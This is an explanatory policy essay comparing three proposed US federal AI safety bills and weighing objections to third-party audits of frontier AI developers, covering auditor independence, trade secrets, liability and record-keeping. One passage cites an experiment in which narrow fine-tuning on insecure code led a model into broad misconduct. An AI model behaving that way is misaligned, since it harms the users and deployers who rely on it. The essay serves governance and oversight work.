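*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three proposed federal laws that were under discussion in early December. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up a system for evaluating advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones. None would override stronger state laws.

| Proposal | Testing | Outside review | Power to stop a release |
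|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act (revised) | Evaluations, without binding federal safety standards | Independent verification organisations | The government could block dangerous models |
| MONITOR Act | Evaluations before approval | Independent verification organisations | No release of an advanced model without approval |
| SAFE AI Act | Tests before internal or public use, against government standards | Government evaluators inside the companies | The Commerce Secretary could block a release or order an emergency halt |

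It is less clear how each proposal would affect record-keeping than who would test the models. The July version of the FRONTIER Act, which Representatives Jay Obernolte and Scott Franklin proposed, included model cards (short documents that describe a model), risk-management frameworks, independent audits and incident reports, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). An investigator could learn from these what the developer knew about the finished model, but they would not by themselves preserve the rewards or training examples that explain its habits.

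The MONITOR Act, which Senator Adam Schiff introduced on 3 December, could have the greatest effect on records because a regulator can reject an application that lacks them. If approval depended only on test results, the investigator would have only a list of tests the model had passed. Schiff had earlier praised the idea of truly independent monitors inside AI companies in *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands* (2026).

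Evaluators working inside the companies, as the SAFE AI Act proposes, could look at data and reward signals while the developer still has them. The Act's sponsors also want safety frameworks, incident reporting and more transparency, according to the Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026). A later investigator, though, would depend more on what the developer saved than on what the evaluators saw. The sponsors were still asking experts for comments on the text in November, so there was time to add a list of what developers should keep.

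Hashim and colleagues consider the SAFE AI Act the strongest of the three, and it is the only one with sponsors from both parties. They think its biggest weakness is that most of its measures would start only after 18 months. Evidence about any model trained in the meantime could be gone by then.

### Objections and replies

Starting with the largest companies leaves out a lot of possible harm. A small firm can download an open model, fine-tune it badly and sell it to hospitals. As the experiment with insecure code showed, even narrow fine-tuning can cause broad misconduct. Brundage and colleagues deal mainly with models whose weights are private, and acknowledge that only part of their framework suits open ones. They argue that safety improvements in a frontier model benefit everything built on it, and that nobody can fully trust an audit of a product whose underlying model hasn't been audited.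 This is a good reason to start with the frontier developers, but auditing them doesn't help when the small firm's own fine-tuning caused the fault. That firm should at least keep its fine-tuning examples and a copy of the original model. Both are cheap to store, and they would let an investigator compare the model before and after fine-tuning.

Auditors may also go easy on the companies that pay them. The accounting scandals at Enron and Wirecard, which both collapsed after frauds, showed what can happen when auditors get most of their income from a few large clients. Auditors of frontier AI would find it hard to avoid depending on a few clients. In other fields, an auditor's independence comes into question when one client provides more than 10 or 15% of its fees. If an auditor worked only for the six companies in the White House accord and earned the same from each, each would provide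 16.7% of its fees.

Brundage and colleagues suggest that auditors could also take on other kinds of work, and that a public body should be able to inspect audits and withdraw an auditor's accreditation. Another option is a self-regulatory organisation, an industry body whose rules have the force of law. Lawfare reports that the US government is considering one for AI. Critics fear that the industry would capture it, but the article argues that careful governance rules and a supervising agency can prevent this. Both safeguards depend on officials who understand the technology and don't hope to work for the companies later. Paying auditors from a fund that all developers contribute to, and having a regulator choose who audits whom, would remove the most direct pressure on auditors.

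Another worry is that oversight would protect large companies from competition, because they can afford it and newcomers can't. The usual reply is to exempt small developers. Congressman Jay Obernolte's office says his supporters make this argument for the FRONTIER Act, and that linking the duties to research spending spares smaller innovators from unnecessary federal rules. A developer that just met the July bill's spending threshold would spend about $333 million a year on average, so a $1 million audit would cost about 0.3% of that spending.

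But a legal exemption may not be enough. Brundage and colleagues hope that passing an audit will give companies a competitive advantage and that audits will become a normal part of entering the market. A start-up with a budget of $5 million might then need a $1 million audit to win a hospital's business, even if the law didn't require one. Buyers could reduce this problem by accepting a level 1 audit for less risky uses, or by giving a start-up credit for building on an audited model.

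Developers can reasonably object that deep access exposes trade secrets, especially if the auditors also work for their competitors. Companies planning a merger solve a similar problem by letting a small, separate team read the sensitive documents in a closed environment. AI auditors could likewise work on the developer's premises and publish only a redacted report. METR did much of this at OpenAI in July. There is less experience with audits of weights and training data. Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute have tried a system that protects both the model and the auditor's tests, but only on small models that were not in commercial use. Secrecy could also hinder the pharmacy's investigator, who might see only the redacted report, so a regulator should keep the complete one.

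Finally, audits might displace stronger remedies. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball, 2025) proposes that private bodies, supervised by government, certify developers who volunteer. In return, those developers would be protected from lawsuits over customers' misuse of their models. If certification were easy to get, the public would lose the ability to bring those lawsuits and get only weak oversight in exchange. Brundage and colleagues reply that audits should add to regulation, not replace it, and that legal protection for auditors must not leave victims with no one to sue.

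Congress could also strengthen audits and liability together. The SAFE AI Act would make developers liable for unintended actions their models take against third parties. A 2025 Senate bill would treat AI systems as products and let individuals sue the companies that develop or deploy them, according to Faegre Drinker. Even under Ball's proposal, the pharmacy's customer might keep her claim against the developer, because asking about a blood thinner before a tooth extraction would be hard to call misuse. She would still need evidence of what caused the bad advice, and a certificate would provide it only if certification required the developer to keep its training records.
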